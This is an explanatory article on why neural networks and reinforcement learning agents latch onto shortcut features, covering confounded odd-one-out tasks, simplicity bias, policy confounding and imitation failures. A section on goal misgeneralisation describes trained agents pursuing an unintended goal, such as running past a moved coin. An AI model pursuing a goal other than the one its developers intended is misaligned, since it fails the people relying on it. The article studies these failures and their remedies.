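# Learning from explanations as a remedy for shortcut features and causal confounding in reinforcement learning

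## Reward, confounded features and the odd-one-out task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and reward. Nobody shows the program the right action. It tries something, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts itself to get high numbers more often. When several features of a situation go together with success, the number does not show which of them mattered, and the program may come to rely on the wrong one. In 2021, a team at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, proposed a remedy inspired by human teaching. In the published version, *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) gave the learner explanations along with the reward and trained it to predict them.

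The field has a small basic vocabulary. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the methods, describes an *agent* that interacts with an *environment*. At each step the environment sends the agent an *observation*, such as a camera image, and the agent answers with an *action*, such as a step to the left. The rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action is its *policy*. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the policy a precise form: for every state x, π(·|x) is a probability distribution over the available actions, so a policy may be certain of one action or spread its bets. The *reward* is the number that comes back. One run of the task from start to finish is an *episode*, and the agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected total over an episode:

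V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, R is the function that assigns the reward, and E is the average over all random outcomes. The formula scores a policy only by its actions in the states that come up. Two policies that take the same actions in all of those states therefore have the same value, even if the reasons built into them differ.

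In the work that follows, the policy is part of a *neural network*, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. The network takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each action. The layers in between compute the network's *representation* of the scene. A representation may keep an object's colour in a form that later layers can easily use, while its texture is hard to extract or missing. To train the network, engineers define a *training loss*, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what they want, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. For an agent, the main part of the loss comes from the reward.

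The *training distribution* is the range of situations that the training examples come from, and the *test distribution* is the range in which the network is later tested or used. The two often match, because developers commonly collect one dataset and split it at random. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), a paper about networks that sort inputs into two classes, points out that many different models can do well on the test data from such a split, and that some of them rely on features that become irrelevant or misleading once the data change. The training objective does not rule these models out, since it measures errors only on data from the training distribution.

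### Three policies with the same reward

In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, an agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward of 1 for walking up to the right one and 0 for any other. In every training episode, three of the objects match in colour, shape and texture, and the rewarded object differs from them in all three. The table shows three such training episodes and one test episode (the objects are only examples).

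| Episode | Object A | Object B | Object C | Object D | Unique colour | Unique shape | Unique texture | Earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | purple striped pentagon | purple striped pentagon | green solid triangle | purple striped pentagon | C | C | C | C |
| Training 2 | blue checkered tee | red solid square | red solid square | red solid square | A | A | A | A |
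| Training 3 | green checkered pentagon | green checkered pentagon | green checkered pentagon | lavender striped square | D | D | D | D |
| Test | purple striped pentagon | green striped pentagon | purple striped triangle | purple solid pentagon | B | C | D | (depends on what the tester wants) |

An agent would do well in training by going to the object with the unique colour, the unique shape or the unique texture. All three policies choose C, then A, then D, and collect the full reward every time. Features that always occur together in this way are *confounded*, because the reward is the same whichever one the agent uses. The test episode separates these features by giving each kind of uniqueness to a different object, with object A, which has no unique attribute, as a distractor. This *deconfounded test* is the only episode in the table where the policies choose different objects. An agent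 that goes to B has been using colour, and one that goes to C has been using shape.

"Confounding" here has a meaning closer to the one used in experimental design than to the one in everyday statistics, where a confounder is usually a hidden third factor, such as warm weather that raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries. NIST's engineering handbook page *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes confounding as losing the ability to estimate some effects. In its example, an experimenter runs fewer trials by setting a third factor according to the product of the settings of two others. Her estimate for the third factor is then the sum c₃ + c₁₂, its own effect plus the interaction of the other two. Her data can't separate these effects, so she has to assume, on grounds other than the data, that the interaction is small.

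In the table, the object with a unique colour always has a unique shape too. Particular colours are not tied to particular shapes. Green appears on a triangle in one episode and on pentagons in another, so the network has many chances to learn to distinguish colour from shape. An agent could therefore perceive every attribute perfectly and still have no evidence about which kind of uniqueness to follow.

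More episodes of the same kind do not help distinguish the three policies, because in each one they choose the same object and receive the same reward. A policy that follows the majority vote of colour, shape and texture earns just as much, so there are more than three candidates. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) calls such data "underspecified" because several hypotheses describe them equally well. Ordinary training still ends with one of these hypotheses, and networks tend to favour those based on features that are easy to learn. The paper's method starts by training several outputs side by side, which must agree on the training examples but differ on unlabelled test examples. This reveals the rival hypotheses even when a spurious feature always accompanies the label, but it cannot rank them by their fit to the training labels, because they all fit.

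A handful of training episodes of a different kind, built like the test row and with a reward attached, would separate the three policies at once, but somebody has to know which coincidence to break. Varied data alone also has limits. The post *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* ("OOD" means out of distribution, outside the range of the training data) quotes an argument for this. People in shorts reliably eat ice cream when the sun shines, but not otherwise. If the data don't record sunshine, the link between shorts and ice cream shifts with the weather, and a model trained on every sort of day learns only the average link for its own mix of days.

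### Two ways out: explanation and intervention

If the reward does not settle the question, the answer has to come from information outside the reward or from an *intervention*, an action that sets a variable from outside so that its effects can be distinguished from correlation. *Show and tell*, a psychological study by Nam, Hughes and colleagues of how people learn causal structure, gives an example. A device has three components with lights, A, B and C. Somebody who repeatedly sees A and B light up together concludes that they are connected, but cannot tell whether A switches on B or B switches on A, because both arrangements can produce the same statistics. If the person switches A on by hand and A drives B, then B should light up too. If B drives A instead, B will light up only when it happens to do so by itself. Watching gives p(y|x), the probability of y given that x was seen, while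 intervening gives p(y|do(x)), the probability of y given that somebody made x happen. The person could also learn the direction by being told "B activated because A activated".

The researchers gave 156 people such devices, with ten trials for each, and asked them to draw the connections. Guessing would get a third of these right. In an exploratory analysis, people who only watched scored about 44% after ten trials, no better than at the start, while people who received only explanations reached about 71%. Those who had both did no better than those with explanations alone. This shows that a true statement about causes can be more useful than several further observations. The result does not carry over directly to a network that starts without any language, because the explanations were always true, if not always very informative, and the participants were adults who already knew what "because"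 means.

A reinforcement learner in the confounded room cannot usefully intervene just by choosing objects. It can choose any object, but each one is unique in all three attributes or in none, so no choice separates colour from shape. The agent would need to change one attribute and leave the others alone, for example by repainting one of four identical objects and then seeing whether that object earns the reward. Lampinen and colleagues gave their agents this ability in a separate version of the task.

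The other route is language explanation, which Lampinen and colleagues define as a string "indicating a relationship between a situation, the agent's behavior, and abstract task structure". In their example, an agent that has just turned on an oven is told that doing so heats the oven, to prepare for baking. The message links the agent's action to its effect and to a goal. A true statement such as "The oven is silver" is not an explanation unless the oven's colour matters to the task.

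The definition is broad. It includes *reward explanations*, which come after the choice and name the feature that made it right or wrong ("Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped"). Most people would call these explanations. It also includes *property explanations*, which come before the choice and describe the task-relevant features of the object in front of the agent, for example as a red horizontal-striped triangle in the corner. These look more like plain descriptions. The researchers argue that no description can list everything, so a good one picks out what matters, but they concede that the boundary is vague. That concession is fair, because in the basic version of their task the property explanation names every attribute that can matter, including those irrelevant to the current episode. It therefore narrows the possibilities without identifying the correct object.

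In the confounded room, an agent earns the same reward whether it chooses by colour, shape or texture. An explanation that mentions only colour adds information that the reward does not contain, namely which feature the designer had in mind. The deconfounded test can measure whether the agent's later choices follow that explanation.

### The odd-one-out task

All these experiments grow out of one simpler game. In the basic *odd-one-out task* there are four objects, and the agent must pick the one that is unique along the relevant dimension. Nobody announces which dimension that is, and it changes from episode to episode. Along the other dimensions the attributes come in pairs, two of one kind and two of another. The pairs are what makes the game hard, as a worked episode shows. It follows an illustration by Lampinen and colleagues, with the attributes filled in to match:

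| Object | Colour | Shape | Size | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | purple | pentagon | large | striped |
| B | green | pentagon | small | striped |
| C | purple | triangle | small | solid |
| D | purple | triangle | large | solid |

The answer is B, the only green object. Suppose the agent has looked at A, B and C but not yet at D. So far, A is the only large object, B the only green one, and C the only triangle and the only solid one, so each of the three could be the odd one out. D is large like A and a solid triangle like C, so once the agent has seen D, only B's color is still unique. If the agent left out A or C instead, B and D would both look unique in some respect.

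If B is left out, A stands out from the remaining objects by shape and texture, and C by size, but both are wrong answers. An agent could still infer that B is the odd one, since three purple objects cannot form two pairs, but only if it had already mastered the rules and compared the three objects along every dimension. Lampinen and colleagues write in their slides for a talk, "Proper subsets don't reveal the answer!" They call the result a hard credit-assignment problem because it is hard to tell from only a 1 or 0 which of the many comparisons deserved the credit.

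Lampinen and colleagues built the game in two environments. One is a flat grid of 9 by 9 tiles with a wall around it. The agent sees it from above as an image of 99 by 99 pixels. It starts in the centre and has 128 steps to choose an object by walking onto its tile. At each step, it can move one tile in any of eight directions or stay put. Objects vary in colour (19 possibilities), shape (11), texture (6) and type of position (4, such as in a corner or against a horizontal wall), giving 5,016 combinations. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

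The other environment is a three-dimensional room that the agent sees in the first person. The agent can move, look around and grab an object that is close enough and in view; bumping into an object only pushes it. The objects vary in size instead of shape, and there are fewer values overall: ten colours, three sizes, six textures and three types of position. An episode lasts at most 450 steps. The limited view makes this environment harder, because the agent can seldom see all four objects at once and often has to compare the one in front of it with others it remembers. If it didn't store an object's texture when passing it, it cannot use that texture later.

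Lampinen and colleagues stress that an agent could in principle learn the basic game from reward alone. An agent that looks only for the unique colour will fail whenever shape or texture is the relevant dimension, and the missing rewards count against its policy. In the confounded version, a policy that uses colour alone already earns the maximum reward, so reward does not correct it.

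## Why training settles on the easiest feature

In the confounded room, colour, shape and texture all earn the full reward, so the reward doesn't explain why an agent ends up using colour. The cause is the training algorithm, usually *gradient descent*, which adjusts each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. Once a network confidently gets an example right, no small change lowers the loss on that example by much, so the example hardly moves the weights. A feature learned early can therefore leave too little error for the network to learn the others. Researchers have studied this effect mostly in networks that classify inputs, where a correct label replaces the reward and the mathematics is easier to follow.

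### How one feature crowds out another

An illustration with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. It uses logistic regression, about the simplest model that gradient descent can train. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features that both match the label but differ in amplitude: x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y. The model computes a score called the *logit*,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), that the label is +1. The product yz is the *margin*. It is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. With the standard loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)), gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

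dw₁/dt = 3s and dw₂/dt = s, where s = 1/(1 + e^(yz))

The error signal s is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label, and both weights grow in proportion to it. The strong feature's contribution to the margin, 3w₁, grows at the rate 9s, while the weak feature's contribution, w₂, grows at the rate s. Amplitude counts twice because it makes the weight grow faster and also multiplies the weight's effect. If both weights start at zero, the strong feature's contribution therefore stays nine times as large as the weak feature's as they grow.

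| Training time (arbitrary units) | Margin | Share of the strong feature | Share of the weak feature | Error signal s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 0.84 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 15.2 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

At a margin of 5, the error signal has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007, and learning has almost stopped. Now suppose that in a test example the two features point to opposite labels. The strong feature adds 4.5 toward one label and the weak feature adds 0.5 toward the other. The difference is 4, so the model gives the strong feature's label a probability of about 0.98.

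The weak feature's share is small partly because it is learned slowly and partly because the strong feature removes the error that would have driven its growth. If the weak feature were the only one in the data, it would contribute 2.6 after the same 15.2 units of training, not 0.5. Longer training does not increase its share, since going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 10 takes more than 2,000 further units and leaves the ratio of strong to weak at 9 to 1.

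*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to strong and weak features. For a simplified network with two coupled features, they proved that strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both axes. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow straight gap between the classes, and the same network then separates them using only the horizontal axis, even though the boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual *regularisers*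 (additions to training meant to stop a network from fitting accidents of its data) did not restore the curve, but a penalty on the size of the logits did.

The features in the logistic example are free of noise, so the error can shrink towards zero before the weights have balanced out. If the features predict the label only most of the time, some error always remains, and a linear model can keep rescaling its weights until amplitude no longer matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested this noisy case with data generated from two hidden features, varying separately how well each one predicted the label and how strongly it appeared in the input. Linear models were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a model rely on the more prominent feature more than the statistics justified, even though that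 feature predicted the label imperfectly, and deeper networks relied on it more.

### What makes a feature easy

A feature can also be easy to learn for reasons other than its amplitude. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which features a network can detect before any training. They generated 100,000 images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and passed a selection of them through two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with random weights. They then trained a *decoder*, a simple linear classifier, to identify each feature from the activations in the upper layers. The decoder did better than chance on all three features, and was most accurate on colour, followed by shape and then texture. It identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet.

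The features that were easier to decode from the untrained networks were also the ones the trained networks favoured. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded nearly perfectly from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less well. When shape and texture competed, shape was easier to decode. In some layers the less favoured feature was even harder to decode than before training, so the network had partly erased it even though it predicted the label. Inspecting an untrained network takes little compute, and Hermann and Lampinen suggest doing so to find out in advance which features a model might use.

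Size also affects which feature a network relies on. Hermann and colleagues found that, in images containing a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, a ResNet-18 relied on whichever object covered more pixels, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. This may partly explain why image classifiers so often rely on the background. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) traces the early advantage of such cues to variance, or how much the raw inputs differ from one another. Its test case is a set of handwritten digits in which 90% of one class is red and 90% of the other is green. The two directions along which these images vary most mainly encode colour, so a network learns colour early.

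A common explanation for shortcuts is that gradient descent tends towards the decision boundary with the largest margin. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that this cannot be the only cause. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network as linear in its weights. In this approximation, learning splits into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue, and the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. Shortcut features belong to the patterns with large eigenvalues, and they still dominate the output when the margin is controlled.

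### How strong the bias can be

The tendency of training to find simple solutions is called *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simple if a classifier needs few linear pieces to separate the classes with it. One of the paper's features needs only a single threshold, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the axis, so a classifier needs four thresholds. Both features predict the label perfectly.

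To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. Shuffling all the slab features at once changed neither the network's performance nor its confidence in individual answers. The result held even with 249 slab features and only one simple feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks had enough capacity and data to learn the slabs, but the simple feature kept them from doing so.

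In one image dataset, each example joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four modern image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digits, and swapping the photographs did not change their predictions. Yet one of these networks, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

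Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which the simple feature was no longer as predictive as the slab features. They added noise until a classifier using the simple feature alone could be right at most 95% of the time, while each slab feature still allowed 100%. Networks trained on these data scored about 95% on new examples and did not use the slab features. They scored between 98% and nearly 100% on the training examples, so they seem to have memorised many of the cases that the simple feature got wrong. The errors on those cases could have taught the networks to use the slab features, but memorisation removed those errors. Varying the learning rate, batch size and two other training settings did not change the outcome.

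Hermann and Lampinen found a similar trade-off in a network trained on strings of 32 binary digits. The first half of each string contained an easy feature, which a linear layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two digits is 1). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network used it when the easy feature was a poor predictor. But when the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it, even though the hard feature was still the better predictor.

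These datasets are artificial, and their designers chose how much the features differed in difficulty. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in image tasks where fine texture carries most of the information. Networks relied on a few coarse cues even though the many fine ones predicted better, and learned the fine ones when no simple cues remained in the training set.

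A network may retain traces of a feature that does not affect its output. Hermann and Lampinen could usually decode irrelevant visual features from trained networks at rates above chance, though less well than before training. With the binary strings, they could decode the easy feature even when it was useless, but they could decode the hard one reliably only from networks that were using it. A more powerful nonlinear decoder hardly did better. The raw digits needed to compute the hard feature were still decodable, with about 80% accuracy for a single digit, but their combination was not. On the joined digits and photographs, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) used a spectral analysis, which ranks the components of a network by importance, and found that networks do respond to the photograph. The word "ignore" therefore needs qualifying, although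 the shuffling results still hold.

Easy features dominate a network's internal activity even when the task also requires hard ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network with separate outputs for two features of the same input. The easy feature was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to predict both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in activity in its last hidden layer. The easy feature's share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one.

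The easy feature seems to dominate partly because the network learns it first. When the three researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more of the layer. Part of the remaining gap comes from the many ways in which a network can compute a hard feature. When the analysis counted every pattern in the four digits as belonging to the hard feature, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but not in those that had learned both together. The bias also has exceptions, which show that how easy a feature is depends on the network as well as the feature. ResNets trained to report colour, shape and texture represented shape most strongly, although they learned colour fastest, and one combination of optimiser and regulariser slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of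 training.

### When more data moves a network off the shortcut

An account from 2026 approaches the same bias from the data instead of the weights. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a problem of sending a message. A sender wants to transmit the labels of a dataset, in as few bits as possible, to somebody who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a rule that predicts the labels and then spend a few bits on each label to make up for the rule's uncertainty. Leaving out a term that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message is

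model cost + N × excess data cost

Here N is the number of examples, the model cost is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and the excess data cost is the average number of extra bits per label that the sender pays because the rule predicts less well than the best possible one. With few examples the model cost dominates, and a crude rule gives the shortest message. With many examples the second term dominates, and a complicated but accurate rule pays for itself. A shortcut and a better rule break even at

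N* = (extra model cost of the better rule) / (bits it saves per example)

Suppose the better rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example. The shortcut then gives the shorter total description up to 10,000 examples, and the better rule does beyond that. More varied training data can make the shortcut less reliable. If the better rule then saves 0.4 bits per example, the switch comes at 5,000 examples. In perfectly confounded data the better rule saves nothing, so the shortcut gives the shorter description no matter how many such examples are added.

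Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on networks trained to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Colour was a simple shortcut. Watermarks at the edge of the image were a very accurate cue, but a network could use them only by memorising many arbitrary patterns. The researchers trained networks on datasets of many sizes and found the size at which each network switched to a different main feature. Across their configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it compares rules that share no features, but the networks switched gradually.

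The model cost in these predictions was also measured with neural networks. The researchers trained a network on data in which only one feature predicted the label and added up its excess errors until it had learned the feature. A rule counts as "simple" if such a network learns it from few examples. The theory takes ease of learning as given, so it does not explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It uses measurements of each feature separately to predict which one a network will rely on when both predict the label. The gradient account complements this by following a single training run and showing how learning the early feature removes the error from which the network would learn the later one.

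The two accounts also suggest different remedies. Under gradient starvation, more passes through the same data help little, while under the compression account, more examples can help, provided that the shortcut sometimes fails. The noisy dataset of Shah and colleagues can be used to estimate how many more examples that could take. Without the simple feature, a network that had not learned the slabs would have to guess, so learning them would save one bit per label. With the simple feature, the network is uncertain about only one example in ten, so learning the slabs saves about 0.1 bits per label. By the formula, it then takes roughly ten times as many examples for the bits saved to exceed the bits needed to describe the slabs. A dataset large enough to teach the slabs on their own may therefore have been much too small to teach them next to a 95% shortcut. The search over training settings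 would not have revealed this, because it did not vary the dataset.

The preference for simple features also protects networks from some bad rules. In the experiments of Marty and colleagues, the shape of the digit was harder to learn than colour but easier than the bank of watermarks. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape, which still predicts the digit when conditions change. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which predicted better in training but would fail when the watermarks were unfamiliar. The preference therefore favours the right feature within a range of dataset sizes, and limiting the data can act as a safeguard. Pezeshki and colleagues similarly argue that if the dominant feature is the same in training and in use, gradient starvation of the weaker features prevents overfitting. The preference helps when the right rule is simpler than the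 misleading ones, but the training data do not show whether it is.

### The odd-one-out agent without explanations

A reinforcement learner does not receive correct labels, and its choices affect which data it sees, so these results may not carry over to it. The basic odd-one-out game can test whether they do, because an agent that relies only on easy features loses reward there, unlike in the confounded room. Lampinen and colleagues broke down the results in the flat grid world by relevant dimension, with five training runs per agent type.

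Agents trained without explanations quickly mastered the episodes in which position was relevant, such as those with one object in a corner and the rest elsewhere. They partly learned the episodes in which colour was relevant, and hardly learned those that depended on shape or texture. Position is probably the easiest because an agent can tell where an object is without recognising anything else about it. The rest of the ranking, with colour ahead of shape and texture, fits the one Hermann and Lampinen measured in image networks.

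Agents without explanations made no progress on shape and texture in the full game, but they began to learn them when the easier dimensions, position and colour, were taken away. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on reduced versions of the game in which only two of the four dimensions were ever relevant. When these were position and colour, agents without explanations learned as fast as agents with them. When they were shape and texture, agents without explanations were slower but made some progress, which suggests that their failure in the full game was not simply due to networks that could not handle those dimensions. Similarly, the networks of Shah and colleagues learned the slabs once the simple feature was gone.

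The control is only suggestive, because it rests on two training runs per condition and changes more than one thing. With two possible dimensions instead of four, an agent has fewer comparisons to sort out. If the game draws the relevant dimension evenly, shape and texture also come up twice as often. Pure gradient starvation cannot fully explain the failure to learn the harder features either, since an agent that has mastered only position and colour still fails in many episodes and so has plenty of error left to learn from. In those episodes, the credit-assignment problem probably also hinders learning, because an agent that picks at random earns the reward, its only clue, about one time in four.

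## How an agent's own behaviour confounds its data

An agent's data depend on its policy, because what it does at one step affects what it sees at the next, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of examples. As training goes on, the agent settles into a habit and keeps meeting the same few situations, so features that are unrelated in the environment may become correlated in its experience. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) named this effect *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits*.

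One example is an office robot that has learned to fetch coffee and make copies. The shortest way to the coffee machine does not pass through the printer room, so the robot goes into that room only when somebody wants copies. When something blocks the corridor on a coffee run, the robot takes the longer way through the printer room and comes back with copies instead. It had learned to treat being in the printer room as a sign that somebody wanted copies, a link that existed only because of its own usual routes.

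### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small maze with a green and a purple goal at the far end. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows the agent which goal is correct. Reaching the correct goal gives a reward of +1, reaching the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can always see its location, but it seems to need to remember the signal until it reaches a goal.

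An agent can get by without remembering a signal it saw earlier. Suppose that it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, and that both paths are shortest routes. Its location then shows which signal it saw.

| Signal at the start | Path near the end | Does the settled agent get there? | Right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | upper | yes | green |
| purple | lower | yes | purple |
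| green | lower | no | green |
| purple | upper | no | purple |

The path predicts the right goal perfectly in the first two rows, but has no predictive value across all four, each of which is possible in the maze. As long as the agent keeps to its routes, a policy that doesn't retain the signal earns as much reward as one that does, and is simpler.

The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what the environment allows. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's network keeps, for example only the location. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action a,

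R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward in those states with the value Φ(s) that the policy visits. The right side covers every state with that value, visited or not, as if somebody had put the agent there. In the maze, an agent that follows its habit and reaches the green goal gets +1. If somebody placed it on the green goal, the reward could be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour.

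No policy can confound a representation that keeps both the signal and the location, since these are enough to predict rewards and movements in every state. An agent's habits can also make an irrelevant feature useful. An agent that always walks the same route could steer by a clock, because the number of steps taken determines where it is. Suau and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which game-playing agents relied on the game's timer or on clouds in the background.

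To test for policy confounding, the researchers trained agents in the ordinary maze with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from episodes its current policy has just produced. They occasionally moved the agents to a copy of the maze with a patch of ice, which made them slip between the upper and lower paths. Averaged over ten runs, the agents' return on the icy maze first rose and then fell once they had committed to their routes, so they had learned to handle the unusual positions and then lost the ability.

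The researchers also swapped the colour of the remembered signal and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions in the upper right of the maze. By 100,000 steps that influence was gone, although the signal still determined which way the agent set off.

An algorithm that also learns from old episodes is less vulnerable. DQN, for example, trains on samples from a buffer of past experiences. With a buffer of 100,000 experiences, the DQN agents still coped with the ice long after they had settled on a route, but with only the latest 10,000 they got worse, because habitual episodes had pushed out the varied early ones. Making the small-buffer agents take a random action 10% of the time prevented this. For PPO, replacing 20% of the actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-Maze, but random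 noise was not always enough in another environment. Random actions can also be dangerous outside a simulator.

In the confounded odd-one-out room, no choice of object separates the features, so exploration would not help an agent. The T-Maze does contain situations that would separate location from signal, but the agent stops visiting them. Suau and colleagues designed their gridworlds to expose the effect, and they leave open how strong it is in more realistic settings.

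### Earlier cases: the brake light and the coin

Two earlier lines of research described related failures. One concerned *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to act from recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the network is a classifier or regression model that predicts the expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict much of the braking in the recordings from the light. On the road it fails, because it brakes only when the light is on, which happens only when it brakes. With the dashboard masked out, the network would have to predict braking from the presence of pedestrians.

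The researchers tested the idea on two standard control problems and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with or without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, this information was a small symbol on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. When the networks had to act themselves, those without the extra information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The others needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse than the one without it, even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

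de Haan and colleagues found the same symptom in published results on a simulated car. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had roughly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with a wide spread). The expert's last action influences both what the expert sees next and what the expert does next, and so creates a correlation between the two. Once the network drives, its own actions replace the expert's and the correlation changes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this reliance on the previous action the "copycat problem" and describes it as widespread.

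De Haan and colleagues propose using intervention to get information that the recordings lack. They train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, where each subset is a hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's actions. They then either let the network act on different subsets to see which earn the most reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

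The other line of research concerned *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains skilful in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin still had some influence on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

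Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level generalised to coins anywhere in it. Agents needed more variation in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to reach cheese near the upper right corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

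Another of their mazes confounded colour with shape. After training on a yellow line, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 test cases, which fits the finding that image networks learn colour more readily than shape.

These failures differ from policy confounding in the origin of the correlation, which also determines whether the learner could have discovered its mistake during training.

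| Failure | Origin of the correlation | What breaks it | Could exploration during training reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal confusion in imitation | The expert's past actions | The learner acts in the expert's place | No, because the learner only studies recordings |
| Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun | The design of the training levels | Somebody moves the coin | No, because the coin is at the end of every level |
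| Policy confounding | The learner's own settled policy | Something pushes the learner off its usual path | Yes, if it keeps visiting other states |

### Pong and robot arms

Pong also contains a shortcut that comes from the game itself. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball, so its height almost always indicates the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) reports that trained agents rely on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, a discovery it credits to earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues. The agents perform worse when the opponent is invisible or stands still while the ball comes towards them. Neither change should make the game harder for a player who watches the ball. The paper gives no scores, so the size of the drop is unclear.

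Inspecting the agent does not necessarily reveal the shortcut. In one example from Dillies and colleagues, a map of the image regions that mattered to the agent's decision made the agent appear to understand that it should return the ball past the opponent. Their own tool, COMET, is meant to reconstruct a game's rules by fitting equations to the contents of the game's memory. It made a similar mistake in Pong, where it inferred that the ball's vertical speed sets the opponent's speed, because this was simpler than the true rule, in which the opponent's movement depends on its position relative to the ball. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly to see whether the opponent's movement changes with it.

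In robotics, the correlation often comes from how people collect demonstrations. A laboratory usually records a limited set of tasks in a few scenes, and developers pool recordings from many laboratories. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a pooled dataset of more than a million episodes. In a simulated scene, they told three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task that occurred in only one part of the dataset. The policies seem to have selected the task from the scene's appearance rather than from the instruction.

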